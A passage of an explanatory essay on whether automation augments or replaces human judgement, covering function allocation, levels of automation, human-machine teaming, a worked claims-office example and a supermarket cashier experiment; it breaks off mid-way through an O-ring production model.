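# Whether automation augments or replaces human judgement in human-machine teams

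## Automation and human-machine teams

Automation is the use of a machine to do, wholly or partly, something a person did or could do. For example, an air traffic controller at a busy airport takes aircraft that arrive at irregular intervals and spaces them evenly for landing. The controller decides the landing order, gives each pilot a heading, height or speed, and keeps the aircraft clear of each other. A computer can automate the sequencing by working out the landing order and the shortest safe path for each aircraft, which the controller then reads and passes on. The controller is now an operator, a term for anyone, in any occupation, who works with, supervises or takes over from an automated system.

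People disagree about how this affects the controller's judgement. Some argue that controllers who no longer have to work out spacings can give more time and attention to matters that need a person, such as a pilot short of fuel or a thunderstorm over the approach. Others argue that controllers end up approving the machine's sequence, follow the traffic less closely than before, and are poorly prepared to make decisions when the machine fails. The same disagreement exists about cockpits, hospital wards, control rooms and software teams, and it already concerned psychologists in the era of vacuum-tube computers.

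### Dividing the work

Engineers call the decision about which parts of the work go to people and which to machines function allocation. The classic comparison comes from Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, who edited the work of ten psychologists advising the United States on its future air traffic system. They ended up with eleven statements:

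| People do better at | Machines of 1951 do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
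| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading, each function goes to whichever performs it better, the human or the machine. In air traffic control, for example, the computer would calculate landing times while the controller handled unforeseen emergencies.

Fitts and his co-authors used "judgement" to mean diagnosis, or working out what is going on when no rule covers the case. An experienced controller may face an emergency unlike any earlier one and still draw on cases that resemble it, including some the controller has only heard about. They concluded that a system needs people who can judge to the degree that designers fail to reduce its operations to pre-set procedures. How much judgement is left to people therefore depends on the state of engineering, as they acknowledged when they warned that nobody could foresee what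 machines would later do. Sixty years later, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) noted that computers could surpass people, at least under certain conditions, at chess, face recognition and lip-reading, and that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers as well. The list of tasks that people do better than machines has continued to shrink since then.

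Critics have attacked the comparison itself. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that engineers have always compared people with machines on technological terms, which makes people look like unreliable components. Part of their case rests on a misattributed quotation. They credit Fitts with the complaint that engineers had perfected their machines and hardly attempted to improve the worker, but the words come from an early nineteenth-century textbook. The committee's chairman quotes it in his foreword, then endorses the principle that machines should fit people. Their objection still stands without the quotation. De Winter and Dodou report that Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that his attempt at a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also seen a paradox in it, because anyone who understood exactly how a person performs a function could in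 principle build a machine to do the same. An entry may therefore be in the human column only because psychologists have yet to explain it.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description of what gets automated, which is mostly the work that machines do better. They also point out that rival theories about how people and machines complement each other rarely tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. The list is persuasive as a description, but it does not address what the work is like for the person afterwards. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge took up this problem in 1983, when she complained that designers leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. A broader complaint about the same omission is that tasks change when machines take them over from people.

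### Levels and stages

A two-column list cannot show intermediate arrangements. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles, provides a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

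The scale measures how much say the person keeps, but not in which part of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree of automation is then how much of the work the machine does across all four stages, and how little say the person has in it.

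A simple autopilot holds the heading and height a pilot has set. Gathering and analysing information are almost wholly automatic, because instruments sense the aircraft's position and attitude and the autopilot computes how far the aircraft has strayed. The pilot has already chosen where the aircraft should go, but the autopilot chooses which movements of the control surfaces will bring it back, and carries them out. The autopilot therefore has no single place on the ten-level scale. It belongs near the top for holding the aircraft steady, since it acts without asking, and at the bottom for choosing the route, where it offers no help. A hospital alert that warns of a deteriorating patient automates much of the gathering and analysis, and a little of the choice of action if it recommends a treatment, but none of the work of carrying the treatment out.

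Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the ten levels have misled designers. A single scale from human control to machine control implies that more automation always means less human control, and he sees the same assumption in the six levels automotive engineers adopted for self-driving cars. He puts automation and human control on separate axes. A surgical robot can be high on both, because it lets the surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. An airbag is high only on automation, because a crash leaves no time for anyone to intervene.

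He extends the complaint to the four stages, which he thinks imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who made the consequences for human performance their main test of how far to automate. His surgical robot even fits their stages rather well, with high automation in carrying out an action and low automation in choosing it. The old trade-off remains within the choosing stage, where a machine that picks the action leaves the person less to decide.

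### The operator as supervisor

As machines take over more of a task, the operator's job tends towards supervisory control. The operator sets a goal, plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if something goes wrong and learns from the result. For example, the operator of an undersea vehicle might tell it to recover an object and let its computer steer the arm. Supervision can still involve a good deal of judgement, but the operator spends much of the time watching.

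In 1951, the psychologist Fitts and his co-authors distrusted arrangements in which people monitor machines and take over in an emergency. They argued that people grow bored and inattentive during long spells of inactivity, and that someone who takes over needs to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. They proposed instead that machines monitor people. For instance, equipment would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way. People moved the traffic along, and the railways relied mainly on automatic devices to prevent collisions.

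They held this view firmly but did not regard it as settled. They conceded that people do monitor electrical substations and other industrial plant, and they recommended research in such workplaces on how well people do it. Their proposal also shows that a high degree of automation need not reduce the operator to monitoring, since a controller is still busy directing traffic when a machine blocks dangerous instructions.

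### When a machine is part of a team

Supervisory control still divides work into separate tasks, each assigned to one party. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing up tasks cannot account for joint work, in which what one party does depends on what the other is doing. They base their account of teamwork on this interdependence, which also underlies the usual definition of a human-machine team as people and machines whose parts of the same work depend on each other.

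Some of the dependence is unavoidable, as when a robot that can lift fifty pounds needs help with anything heavier. Some is merely useful, as when a person helps a robot that usually recognises a coffee mug but sometimes fails to. Both sorts create further work. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's missing sight, but the person now has to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a controller with a sequencing computer no longer computes the landing order but has to tell the computer that a runway has closed.

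To manage such dependence, each side must be able to do three things with respect to the other:

- observe it, which means seeing its relevant status and what it knows about the task;
- predict it well enough to plan around its next actions;
- direct it, whether by command, by suggestion or by a timely warning.

All three are mutual in a team, but not when a person uses a tool. A carpenter observes and directs a hammer, but the hammer detects nothing about the carpenter.

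These requirements grew out of earlier work by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. In their analysis of human teamwork, they also called for common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share, and for a "Basic Compact". The compact is an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out.

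Klein and colleagues use ice on an aircraft's wing to illustrate what happens when automation fails as a teammate. Ice can reduce the lift on one wing, and the automation compensates without alerting the crew. The pilots may notice nothing until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late and unprepared as the aircraft lurches. The automation flies the aircraft competently but falls short of the three requirements, because the crew could not see how much it was correcting and so could not predict that it was about to reach its limit. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues warn that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late.

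They also conceded that no automation then existing or foreseeable could fully enter into the compact. They thought future machines might take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting language literally and with little feeling for nuance. The remark about language is out of date, now that office workers converse with AI systems every day. But fluent conversation does not show whether a machine can commit itself to anything.

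In practice, researchers draw the line between team and tool much more loosely than these requirements suggest. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed studies of "human-AI teams" and discarded 111 of 252 papers because they used the phrase only to refer to the performance of some system containing people and AI, without describing the arrangement further. The 53 experimental papers they analysed fell into five distinct types of team. In one study, a person and a facial-recognition system controlled entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI flew reconnaissance missions. Interdependence is commonly the feature that separates a team from a tool, but Hughes and Habli find the prevailing definitions too abstract for a researcher to determine which of the two a given system is. A result from one type of "team" may therefore be weak evidence about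 another.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Shneiderman writes that computers are not teammates, collaborators or co-active partners, and he names Johnson and colleagues as the people he disagrees with. He expects designers who drop the idea to make better use of the ways computers differ from people, such as advanced sensing and rich displays, and to be clearer about who is responsible. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) report other critics' argument that the language of collaboration can obscure the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people. Calling a controller and a computer a team also leaves out the people who maintain, calibrate and check the equipment. Long before AI, Fitts and his co-authors reminded readers that automatic equipment needs these people, and that their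 errors can matter as much as an operator's.

Those who keep the word mean something narrower by it. Johnson and colleagues use it to set a design goal, and they say explicitly that the partners' capabilities may be unequal. Klein and colleagues add that people need to think of the machine as a participant to follow what it is doing, so they oppose the advice to build automation that users barely notice. Shneiderman is closer to them here than his rejection of the word suggests. His example of excessive automation is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Pilots could neither predict nor direct it, because the user manual did not mention it and they had no training to override it.

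The defenders can reply that taking part in work does not make an AI system accountable for it. Choudhuri and colleagues use "co-worker" in this way, to describe a practical role, and note that people can take ownership, accept blame and repair a relationship where an AI system may not be able to. The distinction is sound, but it protects accountability only if workplaces observe it. The same researchers surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft, 802 of whom rated the qualities they wanted in an AI co-worker, and found disagreement over whether AI should own outcomes at all. The reply also leaves the objection about hidden labour unanswered, because observing, predicting and directing concern only the parties who interact at the machine, not the people who built it and keep it running.

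## What it means to augment or to replace judgement

Whether or not a machine counts as a teammate, it can change how much the judgement of the person working with it matters. Disputes about this are often confused because different fields use "judgement" for different abilities. Economists usually mean deciding what outcomes are worth. Researchers who study operators usually mean diagnosing situations that no rule covers, as Fitts and his co-authors did. Writers on AI at work often mean deciding whether to accept what a machine has produced. A machine can take over valuing, diagnosing or checking and leave the other two to a person.

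### Valuing, diagnosing and checking

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the economists' sense a formal definition. A decision-maker chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on both. A prediction s carries information about θ. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff given that prediction:

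max over x of E[u(x, θ) | s]

Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to work out the payoff function u, which textbooks treat as known. This work takes time and effort, and they call it judgement. Machine learning makes s cheaper and more accurate, but it does not supply u.

Suppose a lender earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £6,000 on one that is not. A machine predicts that an applicant has a 17 per cent chance of default. The expected payoff from lending is 0.83 × £1,000 − 0.17 × £6,000, a loss of £190, so the lender refuses. But a manager might think that turning away a borrower who would have repaid also costs the lender £500 in future business. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.83 × £500, or £415, which is more than the £190 expected loss from lending, so lending is the better choice. The decision changes only because the manager valued the outcomes differently,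 since the prediction stayed the same.

A lender can take valuing away from its loan officers with very simple software. If the software rejects everyone whose risk of default exceeds 14 per cent, the manager who chose that figure has already done the valuing for every applicant. The officers may still have to diagnose, for instance when an applicant's income stops for eight months and then doubles, and to check, for instance, whether a score belongs to another person with the same name. Other software could take over diagnosing instead. An AI model might infer from an applicant's bank statements that a flood had closed her shop, leaving the officer to check that explanation and decide how much risk to accept for someone in her position.

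The job of deciding what each outcome is worth can also move from one person to another. In a radiology example from Agrawal and colleagues, software gives a liver mass a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Someone still has to decide what a biopsy is worth if the mass is benign and if it is malignant. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the chain of decisions, so a machine that predicts well could give one doctor more scope for judgement and another less.

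In 2019, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed that only people could do the valuing. Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), allows that generative AI provides some aspects of judgement, and it divides judgement into two kinds. Payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given state, such as which treatment suits a disease. This is close to valuing but includes know-how, because a doctor who cannot find a treatment may lack medical knowledge rather than a view of what outcomes are worth. Opportunity judgement is noticing a chance to start or improve a piece of work, such as a change to a product design that nobody has asked for. It is nearest to diagnosing, since the designer has no rule for where to look.

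Most of what researchers know about diagnosing comes from studies of operators. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that an operator who takes over from a failed system needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Chris Johnson's lecture slide *Rasmussen* summarises a similar distinction drawn by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. In rule-based behaviour a person follows a stored procedure, but in an unfamiliar situation they have to set a goal, develop a plan and test it.

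Doctors use "diagnosis" for both familiar and unfamiliar cases. A radiologist who recognises a common fracture is filling in missing information from an image, which economists would call prediction. Diagnosis in the narrower sense begins when the patient's symptoms match no familiar pattern.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, criticise writers on judgement for not separating valuing, which they call setting preferences, from checking, which they call competence in verification. They expect checking, as a skill, to weaken without practice, whereas valuing does not obviously weaken when people hand work to machines. A person can easily be able to do one and not the other. For example, a manager may know exactly how much risk a lender should accept but have no idea whether a credit score is right.

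How much skill people need to check a machine's output is disputed. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, argues that verifying an output requires the same expertise as producing it, and that people who took no part in producing it cannot reliably verify it. This is too strong as a general rule, because a loan officer who could never have built a credit model can still see that it has the applicant's age wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) focuses instead on the effort of checking. It analyzed people answering questions with AI suggestions and found that good suggestions directed them to the relevant part of the material, where they could verify the suggestions. Suggestions failed when they took more effort to verify than the person's own first answer had taken, or when they distracted people from careful reasoning.

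Bainbridge described a harder case, in which a computer following fully specified rules decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound standard for what is acceptable, and Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible. Results can sometimes supply the standard later, as when a borrower defaults, but in a fast process they may come too late.

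### Three tests of augmentation

People who claim that a machine augments someone's judgement may have any of three tests in mind:

- result: the person and the machine together do better than the person did alone;
- influence: the person's decision still changes the outcome;
- independence: the person could still decide without the machine.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the result test mathematically. It defines augmentation as a lower expected loss for the person with AI help than for the person alone, where loss measures how bad the errors are. In its model, λ measures the overlap between the AI system's information and the person's. If λ is below one half, AI help always improves the decision, however weak the system. Above one half, a weak system makes the decision worse, because it adds little new information and the person misuses it. For instance,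 a loan officer might read an applicant's payslips and then treat a score computed from the same payslips as separate evidence.

A person who copies every answer from a better machine passes the result test but contributes nothing. The influence test excludes that person, but it is not enough by itself, because someone who overrules a correct machine answer also changes the outcome. If augmentation means that a person achieves more through their own judgement, it requires both a better result and some influence by the person on that result. Replacement means that the person loses that influence, whether or not the result improves.

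The tests give different verdicts on a calculator, a satnav and an imaginary official who approves nearly everything a machine recommends:

| | Result | Influence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Better | Full, over what to calculate | Usually kept, though slower |
| Satnav | Usually better | Over the destination, seldom over each turn | Often missing in a strange city |
| Approving official | Better, if the machine outperforms the official | Little, unless refusals catch errors | Kept at first, after years of deciding alone |

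The calculator is the easy case because arithmetic is not one of the three kinds of judgement. A surveyor who uses one still decides what to measure and whether the answer is plausible. Agrawal and colleagues describe the spreadsheet similarly, as a tool that took over the recalculation bookkeepers had done by hand and made accountants and analysts far more productive. People who use calculators also seem to keep their independence, at least in schools. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills.

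A satnav takes over more of the decision-making. The driver makes the value judgements, by choosing the destination and perhaps preferring a slower road to a toll, but the satnav works out the route and the driver seldom changes it. Whether it augments the driver's judgement therefore depends on which decision we consider. It also does worse on independence. Margondai and colleagues report a study that linked habitual use with poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

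The official is harder to classify, because someone who approves nearly every recommendation may still be exercising judgement. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. One official refuses exactly those 10. Another refuses 10 at random, nearly all of them sound. Both approve 99 per cent, but only the first improves the result. Margondai and colleagues propose telling such officials apart by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many each official detects.

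Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, warn of human approval becoming a formality. They require that people keep the competence, time, information and authority to detect errors and override decisions. An official who has full authority to refuse but only four seconds for each file has only nominal influence. The same official may still be able to work independently, having decided such cases alone for twenty years. A driver with a satnav can have influence without independence, since they choose the destination but cannot get there unaided.

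Independence matters most where the machine may fail, or where checking its output takes the same skill as doing the work. Wu and colleagues build this into their definition of augmentation, which has six conditions. A workflow should produce a lasting net gain, keep meaningful human control, and make clear who is accountable and how to recover from errors. Over a longer period, it should also let workers keep learning, preserve the route from junior to senior jobs, and keep the work purposeful. A workflow can meet the first three conditions at the start but later stop augmenting anyone, because new staff never get the experience they need to review the machine's output. The definition is demanding enough to exclude a machine that doubled what people's judgement achieved but made their jobs duller. Dull work is a real drawback, but it is a separate issue from whether judgement achieves more.

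### The claims office

Whether a machine augments judgement also depends on how many people the employer keeps. In an imaginary insurance office, ten officers settle 400 claims a day. Each claim takes 12 minutes on average, so the claims take 4,800 minutes in total, or eight hours per officer. A machine then takes over the 300 routine claims, leaving 100 for the officers.

| Officers kept | Minutes available per day | Minutes per remaining claim |
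|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,800 | 48 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 24 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 14.4 |

The machine replaces the officers' judgement on the 300 routine claims however many officers the office keeps. The number it keeps determines whether their judgement can achieve more on the other 100. If all ten stay, they have time to call the claimant or get a second opinion on each remaining claim, and the machine has augmented their judgement if they use that time well. If only three stay, the office saves seven salaries and has mostly replaced judgement.

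The 12 minutes was an average across routine and difficult claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14 minutes now available for each difficult one. If a routine claim used to take 8 minutes, the 300 routine claims took 2,400 minutes a day and the other 100 took 24 minutes each. Three officers would then have almost ten minutes less for each difficult claim than before, and the office would need five officers to keep the time at 24 minutes.

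If officers also spent 2 minutes checking each claim the machine settles, this would take 600 minutes a day. Ten officers would then have 42 minutes for each remaining claim, and three would have 8.4. Wu and colleagues insist that any account of AI's value at work include this effort, along with the time people spend on exceptions and repairs.

Even if the insurer keeps all ten officers, they may not keep 48 minutes for each claim. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) states a "law of stretched systems": organisations use any improvement to work faster or more intensely, until the system is at full capacity again. It quotes a review of military technology in the Gulf War, which found that equipment was meant to ease the burden on operators, but commanders used it to demand more from them. The insurer could likewise take on 1,600 claims a day.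 If three-quarters of these are routine, the officers are back to 12 minutes for each of the remaining 400, but now every claim they handle is difficult.

Woods's law generalises from field studies, and employers can choose to act otherwise, though there is little evidence on how often they do. Wu and colleagues report that firms in Singapore more often redesigned roles because of AI (18.9 per cent) than cut headcount (6.2 per cent). That suggests dismissals are not the usual response so far, but it does not show whether anyone gained time for each decision.

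### Dekker and Woods on substitution

The arithmetic of the claims office assumes that automation changes the time available for the 100 remaining claims but not the work itself. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for lists like Fitts's, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore think designers should ask how people and machines can work together, rather than "who does what". The "Substitution Myth" is Woods's name for the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing the rest of the system.

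Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from operating theatres, where anaesthetic teams had to adapt to new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each procedure, technicians had to connect and label the sensors, set each one to zero, assign the signals to a particular display and call it up, so that rapid changes in blood pressure could be followed. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up each time. The new equipment created this job, so a list of who measures what would not have included it.

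The claims office would change too. Officers who no longer see routine claims may lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which they need to notice an odd one. Someone has to decide which claims count as routine, and claimants may learn to word theirs so that the machine settles them. The 48 minutes would then be spent on a somewhat different job.

Critics of Dekker and Woods mostly accept that automation changes work, but they don't accept that designers should stop allocating functions. Lintern grants in *Work-focused analysis and design* that the complaints about function allocation have merit, but thinks the proposed remedies could cripple the discipline. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of how people and machines complement each other are hard to test, because it is unclear what evidence would prove them false. Designers who follow the advice to make people and machines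 get along must also still choose whether the machine should decide a claim or only recommend a settlement.

Woods himself still compares people with machines, describing artificial agents as literal-minded and disconnected from the world, and people as sensitive to context and having a stake in outcomes. AI systems are much less literal-minded now than in 2002, but people's stake in outcomes remains a reason to leave valuing to them.

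The distinction between augmentation and replacement still holds despite the objection. However much the work changes, one can still ask whether the outcome depends on the person's judgement, and whether that judgement achieves more. A claims officer who now spends all day on suspected fraud has a different job, but the question is still whether her findings affect which claims the insurer pays. Dekker and Woods do rule out deciding the matter task by task, so the office could not count 300 tasks as replaced and 100 as untouched and then add up the total.

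The comparison has to cover the whole workflow, not just a list of tasks. Wu and colleagues propose recording what AI agents may produce, recommend, decide or carry out, where people review or override them, and how the organisation handles unfamiliar cases and failures. Their worked example is a social survey in which an AI interviewer rewords questions and chooses follow-ups, while researchers set the purpose and interpret the findings. A list of tasks would show that the machine interviews and people interpret, but it would leave out how the two tasks affect each other. Rewording a question can change what the answers mean, so researchers who see only the answers may misread them. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to inspect the path each interview took. They also want researchers to design the protocols and do the initial coding of answers themselves, so that the machine's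 version does not anchor their views.

Dekker and Woods's objection is stronger when the purpose of the work changes along with the tasks. An analyst with a spreadsheet can explore questions that nobody would have attempted by hand, so there is no earlier result to compare with the new one. The result test then has no clear answer, but one can still ask whether the analyst's decisions change the outcome and whether the analyst could make those decisions without the machine.

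## The argument that specialisation extends people

The theory of specialisation gives one reason to expect automation to augment people. People who concentrate on fewer tasks usually do them better, so a machine that takes over part of a job might help the person do the rest better. The theory first described people dividing work among themselves, and economists later extended it to machines.

Adam Smith, in *Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave three reasons why people produce more when they divide a job. Each worker becomes more dexterous, nobody loses time switching between kinds of work, and people invent machines that let one worker do the work of many. He opened his chapter *Of The Division of Labor* by crediting that division with most of the "skill, dexterity, and judgement" in people's work, although his three reasons explain speed much better than judgement.

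If specialising pays, why do so many jobs still combine several tasks? The traditional explanation was that markets are often too small, since a village cannot keep a full-time maker of pinheads in work. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that other things limit specialisation more often, above all the cost of coordinating the specialists. If a clinic had one doctor examine patients, a second diagnose them and a third prescribe, each would have to explain the case to the next, and some would sit idle while they waited. The clinic does better to give all three tasks to one doctor.

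Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, suggest that machines offer a way round this limit. Their argument has four steps:

1. Effort on one task makes effort on another task in the same job more costly.
2. Dividing the job between two people removes that cost but adds the cost of coordinating them.
3. A machine can take over one of the tasks with less coordination than a second person would need.
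4. The person then finds the remaining tasks easier, and does more of them or does them better.

A taxi driver with a map app, for instance, can concentrate on driving without having to employ a navigator.

The claim about coordination is the least well supported, because Gong and Png assume it rather than measure it. It is plausible for a payment kiosk, which the customer operates, but less so for equipment like the anaesthetic teams' monitors, which staff had to set up before each procedure.

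### When one task makes another costlier

Gong and Png state the first step of their argument as a condition on the cost of effort. Let C(e₁, e₂) be the cost to a worker of putting effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. The condition is

∂²C/∂e₁∂e₂ > 0

The more effort the worker puts into one task, the harder each extra unit of effort on the other task becomes. Economists call this property increasing differences. Gong and Png offer two psychological explanations. People may find it tiring to prepare for a new task each time they switch, or both tasks may draw on the same limited mental capacity.

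A made-up cost function shows what follows from the condition. Suppose that C = e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂ and that each task needs one unit of effort. A worker who does both tasks bears a cost of 3, of which 1 comes from combining them. Two workers who each did one task would bear a total cost of 2 if coordination were free. In Gong and Png's model, coordination multiplies each worker's effort by a factor κ, so the total here would be 2κ². If coordination adds more than about 22 per cent to each worker's effort, that total exceeds 3 and the employer does better to give both tasks to one worker.

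If a machine does the second task at a running cost of 1, the same as for a person who did nothing else, the total is 2 plus the machine's fixed cost, so automation is worthwhile if the fixed cost is below 1. The machine can therefore be worth having even if it is no better or cheaper than a person at the task it takes over. The worker also has a reason to try harder, because a little more effort on the first task now costs 2 per unit instead of 3.

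The condition may fail in some jobs. Gong and Png mention workers who like variety and find a single task more tedious the more of it they do. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues more generally that doing one task can make people more productive at related ones. A barrister who reads the documents in a case herself, for example, may cross-examine better. If so, workers will keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a closely related cluster adds little or nothing to output. Automation can still be worthwhile in such jobs, but only if the machine is cheap enough to make up for the person's lost productivity.

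### The supermarket experiment

Gong and Png tested their argument in a Singapore supermarket group that was changing the cashier's job. At an ordinary counter, the cashier scans and packs the shopping and takes payment, while at a "scan-only" counter the cashier still scans and packs but the customer pays at a separate kiosk. Four stores temporarily had both kinds of counter. Over 38 days in December 2017 and May 2018, Gong and Png had store managers move cashiers between counters each day, without telling the cashiers about the experiment. They analysed about 152,000 transactions by the 38 cashiers who worked at both kinds.

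A cashier who takes no payments will obviously serve more customers, so Gong and Png measured the speed of scanning, the task that the cashiers kept. Cashiers scanned 10.9 per cent faster at scan-only counters (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 17 per cent), after adjustment for differences between cashiers and between hours of the week. Without those adjustments, or any for differences between stores, the gap was 6 per cent and could easily have arisen by chance, so the finding depends on comparing the same cashier at both kinds of counter.

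At an ordinary counter, a typical customer needed 0.532 minutes of scanning and 0.126 minutes of payment. Gong and Png calculate that removing payment would raise the flow of customers from 1.52 to 1.88 a minute, and that faster scanning would raise it again to 2.11. On these figures, the indirect gain from faster scanning is over 60 per cent as large as the direct gain from removing payment. The calculation implies a total rise of 39 per cent, but the number of customers served per counter hour rose by only about 21 per cent. This is probably because nearly half a minute passed between customers at both kinds of counter, and the kiosks did little to shorten that gap.

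The slower cashiers gained most, which the theory predicts if they were slow because combining the two tasks took them more effort. But part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a cashier who happened to have a bad run at the ordinary counters would look both slow at first and much improved afterwards. The relation also halves when Gong and Png leave out three cashiers with extreme speeds, although it remains statistically significant.

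Gong and Png also looked for direct evidence that one task made the other take more effort. At ordinary counters, a cashier who scanned 1 per cent faster took about 0.66 per cent longer to collect payment. Because a long queue might make a cashier hurry through both tasks, they used differences in scanning speed that came from how many vegetables the customer had bought, which the group sells in packs with barcodes that are easy to scan. But these packs should save the cashier effort, whereas the theory is about what happens when she exerts more. Customers may also take longer to pay when the scanning finishes sooner, because they have had less time to find their money. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but does not establish it.

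Several rival explanations fit the data badly. Practice is unlikely to account for the gain, because cashiers were no faster after two days in a row at scan-only counters than after one. Adjusting for time on shift made no difference. Switching less often between tasks may explain a small part of the gain.

The experiment also did not separate automation from specialisation, because no counter had a second person taking payment. Gong and Png say that an ideal experiment would have included one, but supermarkets do not seem to organise work that way. The gain might therefore come from having one task fewer, whether a person or a machine takes it over. Different kinds of customers may also have chosen different counters. Store managers reported that older customers with a lot of coins preferred the kiosks, which count coins automatically. Purchases were similar in size and value at both kinds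 of counter, but the supermarket would not supply data about the customers themselves.

### Speed and judgement

Which task the machine took matters most for the question of judgement. The kiosk took over payments, which are the more demanding and stressful part of a cashier's work, especially in cash. It also removed whatever checking the cashier used to do, such as counting notes and change. The remaining tasks, scanning and packing, need little valuing, diagnosing or checking, and Gong and Png measured only how fast the cashiers scanned. Their result shows that taking away one task can help people do another faster, but it would take a different experiment to show that people also judge better.

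Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to explain why this matters. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining job is handling exceptions, solving problems and dealing with clients, which requires more expertise than before. If software does the most expert part of a job instead, more people can do what is left. The cashiers are an example of the second case. Most of them seem to have been glad of the change, since 83 per cent of cashiers in a related survey preferred the scan-only job. But this benefit is different from the one people mean when they say that automation frees a doctor or a manager for harder decisions.

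The supermarket also had a financial reason to use the kiosks. Gong and Png estimate that they would pay for themselves in 4.3 years if the group could employ 21 per cent fewer cashiers. As in the claims office, the same machine can help the workers who stay while reducing the number employed.

Gong and Png's survey of 402 Singapore taxi drivers comes a little closer to judgement, because finding a route involves planning and decisions. Among the 331 who used map apps, 73 per cent agreed that the app let them focus on driving, and a similar share said it made them less tired. About half of the drivers who never used one thought it would do the same for them. But drivers choose whether to use an app, so those who find it helpful are bound to be over-represented among users.

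The survey supports the theory less well than Gong and Png suggest. They report that drivers were more likely to use an app if difficulty in finding the way affected their driving. Across all 402 drivers, this relation was close to zero. It appeared only among the 166 who agreed that such difficulty affected them, where those who agreed strongly were more likely to use an app than those who agreed somewhat. Gong and Png acknowledge that the survey shows correlations and did not measure how well anyone drove.

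### The focus effect

Speed is a reasonable measure of scanning, but in many jobs one serious mistake makes the work worthless, however fast it was done. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work of this kind. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a single seal, an O-ring, failed. The economist Michael Kremer used the accident in 1993 to describe production in which one weak part can ruin the whole. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe's steps.

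In the model, a worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, so a task that gets hₛ hours has quality a·hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity. Output, Y, is the product of all the qualities. The worker does best to divide the time evenly, which gives

Y = (a·h/n)ⁿ

Suppose that machines now do k of the tasks, each at a fixed quality θ. The worker can spend h/(n − k) hours on each of the others, and output becomes

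Y = θᵏ × (a·h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

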